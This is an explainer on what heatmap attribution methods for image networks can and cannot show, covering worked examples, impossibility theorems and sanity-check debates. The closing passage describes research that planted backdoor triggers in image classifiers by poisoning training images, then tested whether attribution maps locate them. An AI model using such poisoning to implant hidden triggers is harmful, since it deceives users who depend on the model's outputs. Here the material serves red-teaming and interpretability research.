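# Limits of heatmap explanations: which pixels matter and how a network combines them

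## What does a heatmap explanation show, and what does it leave out?

A heatmap explanation colours each part of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. If the network labels a photograph "dog", the heatmap might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the lawn. Researchers also call the heatmap an attribution map or a saliency map, and the procedure that produces it an attribution method.

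People want these maps because a modern network's calculation is too long to follow and its inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own (Bau, 2024, *Salience Maps*). *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical case. Before acting on a model's finding, a clinician must know whether the model has detected a real lesion or an artefact of the scan. An accurate heatmap can help, because lesion and artefact usually lie in different places. It is much less helpful for explaining what the network did with the pixels it used. A network that judges distance from a photograph, for example, may have to compare sizes or heights in the picture, and that comparison is not located at any one pixel.

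### The parts of an image network

An image network is a function that takes a grid of pixels, each with three colour values, and outputs one or more numbers. A classifier outputs one score per label, while a depth network outputs a distance for every pixel. An attribution method explains a single number, so its user first picks one, such as the score for "dog" or the distance at one pixel. Below, x is the image and f(x) is the chosen number.

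Each layer between the input and output computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, then applies a nonlinear step to those sums. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The nonlinear steps make the network hard to explain, because without them it would reduce to one weighted sum of pixels, and a list of pixel weights would describe it completely.

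During training, the layers learn features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 that the early layers of AlexNet, a well-known classifier, detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Most image networks are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers contain attention heads, which determine which other patches each patch takes information from. Many transformers also have a class token, an extra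 unit that gathers information from the patches and is used to produce the final label. Skip connections, also called residual connections, add a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer unchanged.

### Five ways to score a pixel

The most direct method is occlusion: cover part of the image and run the network again. In the version that Bau describes, Zeiler and Fergus moved a small grey square across every location and plotted the change in the output. For a region Q the importance score is

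Δ(Q) = f(x) − f(x with Q covered)

A positive number means the output fell when the region was covered, and a negative number means it rose. In one example, the label "Pomeranian" depended heavily on the dog's face, and in another, "car wheel" depended on the large wheel. The method is slow. According to Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, it takes 1 + (L/w)² runs of the network for squares of width w on an image of width L. For 16-pixel squares on a 224-pixel image, that makes 197 runs. The choice of cover also affects the result, since a grey square, a blur and a black patch each remove different information.

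The gradient method avoids the repeated runs. It computes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel value,

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

and a single backward pass through the network delivers this number for all pixels at once. The number is a rate: it gives the speed at which the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Many maps show only its absolute value. A rate differs from a contribution, as a one-input example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, makes plain. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the whole climb takes place before x reaches 1. At x = 2 the function is flat and the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output.

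Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures importance against a baseline. This is a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, and for image networks it is often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance that each pixel has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

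In the one-input example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each score is therefore a share of the difference between two outputs and has meaning only relative to the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero because the first factor in the formula is zero, even if the network is responding to that pixel's darkness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 runs approximates the integral.

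Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are pixels or regions. Start from the baseline, switch the n inputs one after another to their real values, and note how much the output changes when input i has its turn. Then average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over orders [f(inputs before i, and i) − f(inputs before i)]

Every input not yet switched on stays at its baseline value. The scores again add up to f(x) − f(x′). An exact calculation is infeasible for images because n! is too large. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 by 100 pixel image already has n = 10,000. Practical versions sample a few of the combinations, and many group pixels into regions. They also feed the network images with only some pixels switched on, which may resemble nothing in its training data.

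Grad-CAM works one step removed from the pixels. It takes the feature maps Aₖ of a late convolutional layer, finds a weight for each map by averaging the gradient of the output over all positions (u, v) in that map, and adds the weighted maps together:

αₖ = average over (u, v) of ∂f / ∂Aₖ(u, v)

map(u, v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(u, v) )

A high number means that the features detected around that location together tend to raise the chosen output. The ReLU discards everything that lowers that output. Late feature maps have few positions, so the heatmap is a coarse blob that the software enlarges to fit the photograph. Bau remarks that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice.

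The method has to be adapted for transformers, which lack convolutional feature maps. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, describe the usual substitute, which is to rearrange the patches' internal numbers into a grid. The review *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes maps of the patch features that contribute to the output from maps of the class token's connections to the patches, and notes that published descriptions often leave the exact procedure unclear.

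These definitions give different scores even for a function simple enough to check by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues use f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, so the output is 1. They compare integrated gradients with Shapley values. The occlusion and gradient scores follow from the formulas above. Grad-CAM does not apply because the function has no feature maps.

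| Method | What the number measures | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in the output when this input alone returns to the baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | Rate of change of the output at the actual input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the output change along a straight path from the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Share of the output change, averaged over all orders | ½ | ½ |

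Each of the four rows is correct by its own definition. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised one of the methods, concede that preferring their result to the Shapley values is somewhat subjective. More importantly, nobody could work out the rule "take the smaller one" from any row of this table.

### Four questions about one prediction

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives a more realistic example. VGG-16, a convolutional classifier with 1,000 labels, correctly classifies a photograph of ramen as "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. SmoothGrad, a variant of the gradient method that averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the combination of eggs and chopsticks, or it may have recognised the shape of the bowl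 plus some ingredients. The chapter leaves this open because the maps don't show which explanation is right.

Someone who wants to understand this prediction could be asking any of four things:

- Which pixels mattered?
- Which features did the network find there?
- How did it combine them?
- Does the same rule hold on other images?

A heatmap is meant to show which pixels mattered, as the method defines "mattered". Whether it does so accurately is disputed, but even a perfect heatmap would not show how the network combines those pixels.

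A heatmap cannot show which feature the network responded to, because it gives only one number per location. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution map as a grid of such numbers with the same height and width as the image. If the number over the egg is high, the network may have responded to a yellow disc, a curved edge, the contrast with the broth or something like the concept of an egg, and the number does not distinguish between these. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as a gap between "where" and "what", which leaves people to guess what type of feature the model used. Grad-CAM comes closest to closing the gap because it works with feature maps, each of which belongs to a particular learned pattern. But its formula sums over the feature maps, indexed by k, so the resulting heatmap does not show which pattern produced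 the high number over the egg.

Some heatmaps arguably do take into account how a network combines its inputs. Schinagl and colleagues write that methods which alter the input measure the effects of those changes with higher-order interactions included, and Shapley values test each input together with many others. These measurements do include interactions, but quite different functions can still produce the same map. In the example of the smaller input, occlusion assigns 1 to each of two inputs whose joint output is only 1, and a careful reader could infer from the surplus that the two do not act separately. With 50,000 pixels, the surplus belongs to no particular pair, and the map shows neither which pixels worked together nor whether the network took their minimum, their difference or their product. Shapley scores hide the interaction altogether, since they always sum to the right total.

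Each of these maps applies to only one input. Bau lists this among the drawbacks of occlusion, and it applies equally to a gradient at one point or a path that ends there. The ramen map does not show whether the network would still classify the image as "soup bowl" if the chopsticks were gone or the bowl were empty. Engineers can find useful patterns by comparing maps for hundreds of photographs, but any general rule they infer is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

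Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that heatmaps are useful for finding out which parts of an image a classifier leaves out, but that they omit all information about how it uses the rest. In the best-known illustration of this problem, she shows two heatmaps for a single photograph of a dog. One explains why the image might contain a Siberian husky and the other why it might contain a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same. If the husky map were a sufficient reason to believe the image contains a husky, the flute map would be an equally good reason to believe it contains a flute.

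One photograph is not enough to establish how common this is. Rudin expects it to happen often because such maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whatever label one asks about. If that is the reason, the similarity is a defect of the method, and a better method might fix it. But both scores may really depend on the same fur and outline, with different weights. In that case even accurate maps would match, and the difference between "husky" and "flute" would lie entirely in the calculation, which neither map shows.

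Rudin also objects that papers introducing an attribution method commonly show only the map for the correct label, so readers would never see the flute map. She notes that the maps for all labels could be identical even if the model were always wrong. But a reader who sees only a highlighted dog next to the word "husky" naturally takes it as a sign that the network has recognised the animal.

### New methods, the same kind of map

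Research on attribution continues at a steady pace, and it goes mainly into making the maps sharper, faster to compute or applicable to more kinds of network. WaFR, the method that Danese and colleagues introduced in 2026, is aimed at very large images, such as microscope slides of tissue with up to 5.5 billion pixels. It first replaces each cell of a coarse 4 by 4 grid with a blurred version of itself and measures the change in the output, as occlusion does. Cells with a large effect split into four quarters, the quarters undergo the same treatment, and so on down to small regions. For the parts of the image that this search leaves unresolved, WaFR hides random sets of patches and fits a formula to the outputs:

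output ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the visible patches

On the slides, it needed a median of 176 runs of the network. Covering every small region in turn would take a number of runs that grows with the area of the image.

The fitted formula is a sum with one score per patch, so any joint effect of two patches ends up in their separate scores or in the error. Danese and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the search. If two distant regions carry the same evidence, or matter only in combination, removing one can look harmless even though the network uses it.

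Older methods are also still used, including on models that do much more than label pictures. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a driving model to map which parts of seven camera views are associated with its planned path. In one left turn, the maps for a newer version of the model's image-processing part show attribution around a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the maps for the version it was compared with. The paper says this difference may indicate an additional visual cue associated with the planned path. The maps don't show whether the road user's position, speed or mere presence affected the plan, or whether it made the car yield or swing wider.

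## Can networks that compute different things produce the same heatmap?

They can, and two inputs are enough to show it. Suppose a photograph of a dog has an ear in one patch and a tail in another. Let x₁ be 1 if the ear is visible and 0 if a grey square covers it, and let x₂ do the same for the tail. Three networks turn these two numbers into a score for "dog":

sum: f(x) = x₁ + x₂

"and": f(x) = 2x₁x₂

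"or": f(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)

The sum network adds 1 for a visible ear and 1 for a visible tail. The "and" network outputs 2 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. The "or" network outputs 2 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. When the whole dog is visible, the input is (1, 1) and all three networks output 2. At the baseline (0, 0), all three output 0.

For integrated gradients, the straight path from baseline to input runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1, and each input travels a distance of 1. The score of x₁ is therefore the average slope with respect to x₁ along that path:

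sum: slope 1, so the average is 1

"and": slope 2x₂ = 2α, which climbs from 0 to 2, so the average is 1

"or": slope 2(1 − x₂) = 2(1 − α), which falls from 2 to 0, so the average is 1

The same calculation holds for x₂, and all three networks get the scores (1, 1).

Shapley values also give x₁ the same score in all three cases. They average how much x₁ adds to the output over the possible orders of switching on the inputs. With two inputs, x₁ comes either first or second. In the sum, it adds 1 both times. In the "and", it adds 0 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second. In the "or", it adds 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, because the tail has already raised the output to 2. The average is 1 in each case.

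| | Sum | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output with one input removed | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

Neither method is wrong here. Sundararajan and colleagues ask that an attribution method preserve symmetry, meaning that two inputs should get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline. This seems fair, and all three functions are symmetric in this sense. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 2, so two equal scores must each be 1. Every method that meets both requirements therefore gives this map to every symmetric function that goes from 0 to 2.

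If someone covers the tail, the sum drops to 1, the "and" drops to 0 and the "or" stays at 2. These differences matter to anyone who relies on the "dog" label. When a fence hides the tail, the sum network's confidence falls somewhat, the "and" network fails completely and the "or" network is unaffected.

Gradients and occlusion each give different numbers for the three functions. The two methods agree here because each function changes linearly with either input when the other is fixed. But software usually divides a map by its largest value before colouring it, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) produce the same picture. The map for "or" is blank, which suggests that neither the ear nor the tail matters, although the network needs at least one of them.

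### One number per pixel

The three functions belong to a larger family:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + c(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂)

Setting c to 0 gives the sum, −1 gives the "and", and 1 gives the "or". At (1, 1) the bracket is zero, so the output is 2 for any c. With one input removed, the output is 1 + c. Along the path (α, α), the slope for each input is 1 + c(1 − 2α), and the term containing c averages to zero. The Shapley calculation averages 1 + c from one order and 1 − c from the other, so c cancels again. With c = 50, removing the tail would change the output from 2 to 51, but the scores would still be (1, 1).

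This ambiguity does not depend on the symmetry of the example. At an input such as (1, 2), integrated gradients do separate the sum from the "and", with scores of (1, 2) and (2, 2), but other functions would share each of those maps. Suppose n patches are each either visible or covered, and the output is zero when all are covered. Describing the network's behaviour then takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for every other combination of visible patches. A Shapley map supplies only n numbers, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 − n undetermined. That is one number for two patches (the c above) and 1,013 for ten. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares has 196 patches, which leaves about 10⁵⁹ numbers undetermined. Completeness does not determine them, because it fixes only the total of the scores.

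For Shapley values, a formula in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows where the missing information goes. The score of an input is

φ₁ = own effect + ½ (its interactions with one other input) + ⅓ (its interactions with two others) + …

An input's own effect is how much it changes the output when switched on alone, and an interaction is any change a group of inputs makes beyond the effects of its members and smaller groups. With two inputs, each input's score is its own effect plus half the interaction. In the sum, each input has an own effect of 1 and there is no interaction, so the score is 1. In the "and", the own effect is 0 and the interaction is 2, so the score is 0 + 1 = 1. In the "or", the own effect is 2 and the interaction is −2, because the second input adds nothing to the first, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the same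 even split and adds that, in real datasets with interactions among many inputs, such effects quickly compound and become confused with one another.

The problem also appears within a single map when some inputs act alone and others act together. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) use the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference value for all three inputs. The output is 3, and each input gets a Shapley score of 1. But removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, and removing either x₂ or x₃ lowers it by 2. Sivill and Flach accept that the equal scores make sense as shares of the change in the prediction, but argue that the scores misrepresent how the model behaves. They instead give x₂ and x₃ one joint score. Other researchers have proposed separate scores for interactions.

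Networks can use the same part of a photograph in many different ways. For example, one depth network might judge a car's distance by its size and another by how high up it appears in the picture, but both could produce a heatmap in which the car is bright.

Two networks can also produce the same output on every input but compute it by different steps. The "and" above equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)², so one network could multiply the inputs while another takes half the square of their sum and subtracts half the square of their difference. Sundararajan and colleagues require that the two get identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses only the function's slopes with respect to its inputs.

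They have good reason to want this, because two training runs can reach different internal weights that implement the same function, and they don't want the scores to depend on that accident. They criticize two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, because these can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. However, a method that always gives such networks the same scores leaves out the steps of the calculation by design, so anyone who wants to know those steps has to look elsewhere.

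### The impossibility theorems

All the examples above depend on inputs that act together. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the scores can also mislead when each input acts by itself.

They start from the tasks people use attribution for. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. An engineer may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Both questions are about how the output would behave if an input moved from its present value, within some distance δ. For the loan, the question is whether the function rises or falls over that range, and for the watermark, whether it changes at all.

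The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. In Bilodeau and colleagues' version, complete means that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a range of baselines. With a single baseline this is the completeness defined earlier. Linear means that if the network's function is a sum of separate one-input functions,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

then the score of input j is the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual form of Shapley values for machine-learning models, meet both conditions. The other assumption concerns the networks. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which are straight lines joined at corners. Ordinary networks with ReLU steps satisfy this.

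The proof begins with a model that is such a sum. By linearity, only fⱼ affects the score of input j. Completeness, applied to fⱼ alone, then settles what that score is:

score of j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baselines

The formula uses the function's value at the actual input and its average value over the baselines, but not its slope at xⱼ or anything else about its shape nearby. So whatever shape the function has near xⱼ, we can change it farther away to produce any score.

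Six functions of a single pixel illustrate this. The pixel can range from 0 to 2, its actual value is 1, and the baseline is 0, so every complete method gives the pixel the score f(1) − f(0).

| Behaviour near x = 1 | A function with score 0 | A function with score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | max(−x, x − 1) | x |
| Flat | 0 | min(2x, 1) |
| Falls | min(x, 1 − x) | min(3x, 2 − x) |

Any of the three behaviours can produce a score of 0 or a score of 1. In the bottom right-hand function, the output rises to 1.5 halfway along and then falls to 1. The pixel gets a positive score because the output ends higher than it started, even though making the pixel any brighter at that point would lower the output.

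Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about guessing. They imagine a test that sees only the attribution scores and has to decide whether the model depends on input j near x. Its sensitivity is the probability that it reports a dependence when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. A perfect test has 1 for both. A biased coin that comes up "dependence" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores, the theorem gives

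specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than a coin. The reason is visible in the table. A flat model and a rising model can have identical scores, so the test has to treat them identically, and whatever it gets right about one it gets wrong about the other.

This is a guarantee about the worst case. Someone who has the scores, and knows nothing else about the function, has no grounds for claiming to do better than chance, but the theorem does not show that integrated gradients are wrong about any particular network. For example, the theorem rules out concluding from a score near zero that the network does not use an input, since the flat and the rising function in the middle column both score zero. The reverse does hold, because Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients give zero to any input on which the function does not depend.

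Nobody trains a network to compute min(3x, 2 − x). Training selects functions that fit the data, and these may be well-behaved enough for the scores to be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data. They trained neural networks repeatedly to high accuracy, computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various inputs, and compared the scores with the networks' behaviour near each input. One experiment used models trained on a table of wine measurements and the loan-type question of whether the output rises or falls. Another used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the watermark-type question of whether the output is flat or varies.

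They plotted sensitivity against specificity for the tests, and the results lay close to the diagonal line that represents guessing. They also checked plain accuracy. If 80% of inputs were flat, for example, always answering "flat" would be right 80% of the time without any explanation. The tests based on attribution scores were no more accurate than this kind of guessing. The paper presents these results as curves without a single summary number, so it is hard to say how large any small advantage was. The experiments also used small photographs and wine measurements, a very different setting from that of a modern depth network. But they do answer the objection for these cases, because the networks came from ordinary training and were not designed to mislead.

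### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question exactly and then testing it on the model. For the ear and the tail, the question might be whether the network still recognises the dog with the tail covered, which can be answered by running the network once more on the covered image.

For the question of whether an input matters near its present value, they propose changing that input many times within the chosen range and watching the output. If the network ignores the input, the output never moves, so the procedure raises no false alarms and its specificity is 1. If the network does depend on the input, the chance of noticing grows with the number of runs n:

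sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the size of change worth detecting, δ is the distance within which the input may move, and L is a limit on how steep the function can be. The limit forces any sizeable change to spread over a range of values, so every query has some minimum chance of landing in that range. Without it, the function could change at a single value that no query hits. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 44 runs reach a sensitivity of 99%. If it is 0.001, which a cautious guess at L could produce, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 runs.

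Questions about several pixels at once take more runs of the network. Even if each pixel can only be visible or covered, ten pixels have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Checking them all is feasible for a small classifier, and someone who cares about one watermark can remove it and compare the outputs. This approach is much less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Four runs cover every combination of two patches and show whether the network computes a sum, an "and" or an "or", but for 196 patches the number of combinations is again about 10⁵⁹.

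### Methods and questions outside the theorems

The theorems don't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Gradients are not complete, since for the "and" function they add up to 4 when the output is 2. Occlusion also fails completeness on that function. For the questions that Bilodeau and colleagues ask, the gradient has an advantage because it measures the slope at the actual input, so it can separate the rising, flat and falling functions in the table. However, the slope it gives holds only at that point.

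The theorems also don't apply to a variant of Shapley values that fills in the covered inputs with values that fit the visible ones, but this variant can give a score above zero to an input that the function never uses. Sivill and Flach give the example of a function x₁ + x₃ with an additional input x₂ that always equals x₃ in the data.

The theorems do not apply to purely linear models either, because the proof relies on bends in the function and a linear model has none. Such a model is a weighted sum, so the score of each input is its weight times its distance from the baseline, and dividing the score by that distance recovers the weight exactly.

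In ordinary networks, completeness still guarantees that the scores add up to the change in output from baseline to input. If the model has no interactions, each score is also exactly how much the output would fall if that input alone were returned to its baseline. With interactions, this reading fails too. The tail's score is 1 in both the "and" and the "or", but removing the tail lowers the output by 2 in the "and" and by 0 in the "or".

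The similarly named *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about ranking strongly correlated inputs. It proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models give different orders. Bilodeau and colleagues' result doesn't require correlated inputs or a second model.

Several maps together can distinguish functions that a single map cannot. In the ear-and-tail example, the scores at (1, 0), where only the ear is visible, are (1, 0) for the sum, (0, 0) for the "and" and (2, 0) for the "or". Scientists often combine maps by averaging the size of each input's SHAP scores over a whole dataset, then drop inputs whose average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) studied whether this is safe.

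A function can depend on an input even if that input's SHAP score is zero at every original data point. In one constructed example, a function of two inputs has data points that all lie on a ring. The function varies with the first input, but that input's SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring. This is possible because SHAP combines input values from different data points, and many of those combinations fall off the ring, where the function can take whatever values make the scores zero.

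The fix is to also compute SHAP scores at points made by combining the inputs' values independently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if an input's score is zero at every such point, the function does not depend on that input across those points. A similar guarantee holds for small average scores, and also for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP, however accurate the approximation is. In practice, the user creates these combinations by shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the scores.

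This is an easy fix for a table of measurements. For photographs, it would mean filling each pixel from a different, randomly chosen image, which produces something close to coloured noise. We could still safely ignore a pixel with a score of zero, but a high score would be harder to interpret, because the network might depend on that pixel only in images that no camera would produce.

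## Are heatmaps accurate, and do they help people predict what a network will do?

A heatmap can misidentify which pixels mattered. Even an accurate heatmap can reveal little about what the network does with those pixels. For example, it can correctly score an animal's ear and tail without showing how the network would respond if a fence hid the tail.

A heatmap's accuracy is hard to check because people rarely know which pixels a trained network relies on. Researchers have therefore looked for situations where they at least know how a correct map should behave.

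### Randomising the network

In the best-known test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the heatmap again. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on that learning.

They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the pixels. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing pictures.

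Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop failed because its maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which makes the picture look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave different maps for this network than for one trained on correctly labelled images. The Guided Backprop map changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so someone could easily have mistaken it for a working network's map.

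Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The two look very similar. An edge detector would outline a bird whatever the network had learned, so a crisp outline next to the label "bird" can seem convincing without showing what the network learned.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random. The formula explains both findings. Against a black baseline, black pixels always score zero and bright pixels usually get a nonzero score, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map of almost any network. Randomising the weights changes which parts of the digit count for or against the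 output, but many maps hide this change because they show only the size of the score.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the opposite. They changed the numbers that go into a network without changing its behaviour, then checked whether the map stayed the same. Suppose we add a constant m to every image and correct the bias b of each first-layer unit, which is the fixed number that the unit adds to its weighted sum:

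x₂ = x₁ + m

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The two changes cancel because w·x₂ + b₂ = w·x₁ + b₁, so every later activation and the output stay the same. In the main experiment, one network's inputs were MNIST digits coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other's were the same digits coded from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly.

A network with a single input pixel, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 outputs 1.6 when the pixel's value is 0.8. Shifting the pixel by −1, to −0.2, and raising the bias to 2 leaves the output at 1.6.

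| Method | Score in the original coding | Score in the shifted coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the shifted coding, zero stands for white. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore compare the image with a black picture in one network and with a white picture in the other. Whether this is an error of the method is debatable, since the user has in effect changed the baseline. But Adebayo and colleagues note that people typically set the baseline to zero, so users could easily make this change without noticing.

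Kindermans and colleagues also tested shifts that a black baseline cannot correct for. They added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the network's biases to keep its outputs the same, but the checkerboard still appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would restore the original maps, but only someone who knew how the images had been prepared would know to do this.

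Passing this test is weak evidence that a method is accurate. Guided Backprop passes it, and an edge detector would pass the uniform-shift version, because adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the edges.

### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backprop may have failed because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. Even a random network may react more to the digit than to the background, so the maps for the random and trained networks could both be right to highlight the digit.

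Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which they knew what the right map should look like. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same group of five objects, which included espresso but not baboon, so the network had to learn to ignore half the picture. Once the network had been trained to an accuracy of about 77%, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, it highlighted both photographs. The evidence is only example maps, but they show that the method can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the network, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, since both plain gradients and Guided Backprop meet it on their tasks.

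Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test disagrees with another common way of checking accuracy. They blurred the 30 regions of each image that the map scored highest, one by one, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. It should fall quickly if the map is accurate. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop did clearly better by this measure than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both on the randomisation test.

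Part of the reason is that noise does very well on the randomisation test. Researchers often compare the maps from before and after randomisation with a similarity index that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how far the scores in the two maps rise and fall together, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, σ_AB is zero on average and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an ideal change. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, so their good result may owe something to this.

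Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not react to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the upper layers do, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Skip connections have a similar effect because they carry information past the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, which has many skip connections, the scores for the 1,000 labels after randomising one layer were still strongly related to the original scores. A heatmap that changed completely would then be less accurate than one that changed a little.

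They recommend using the test only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Several of the paper's authors helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does well on the blurring measure, and they acknowledge that this measure also has faults. It feeds the network unnatural images, and the result depends on how one alters them.

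Both the randomisation test and the shift test are still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in an image. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes both tests in a catalogue where weight randomisation is metric number 34. The catalogue's length suggests that no single measure has become standard. Some researchers now test the measures themselves. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) introduces a framework for doing this and checks it using measures designed to fail.

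### Can a map find a planted trigger?

A more direct check is to train a network to react to something conspicuous and see whether the heatmap highlights it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted such triggers in image classifiers by pasting a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changing the label. After training, adding a smiley emoji made the network label 95.8% of photographs "bullfrog". Adding a green star to photographs of wallets made it label them "orangutan" 98% of the time.

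They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing a trigger, using two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The correct answer was a mask with the value 1 on the pasted picture and 0 elsewhere, and they scored each map by its correlation with this mask. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which has no access to the network.

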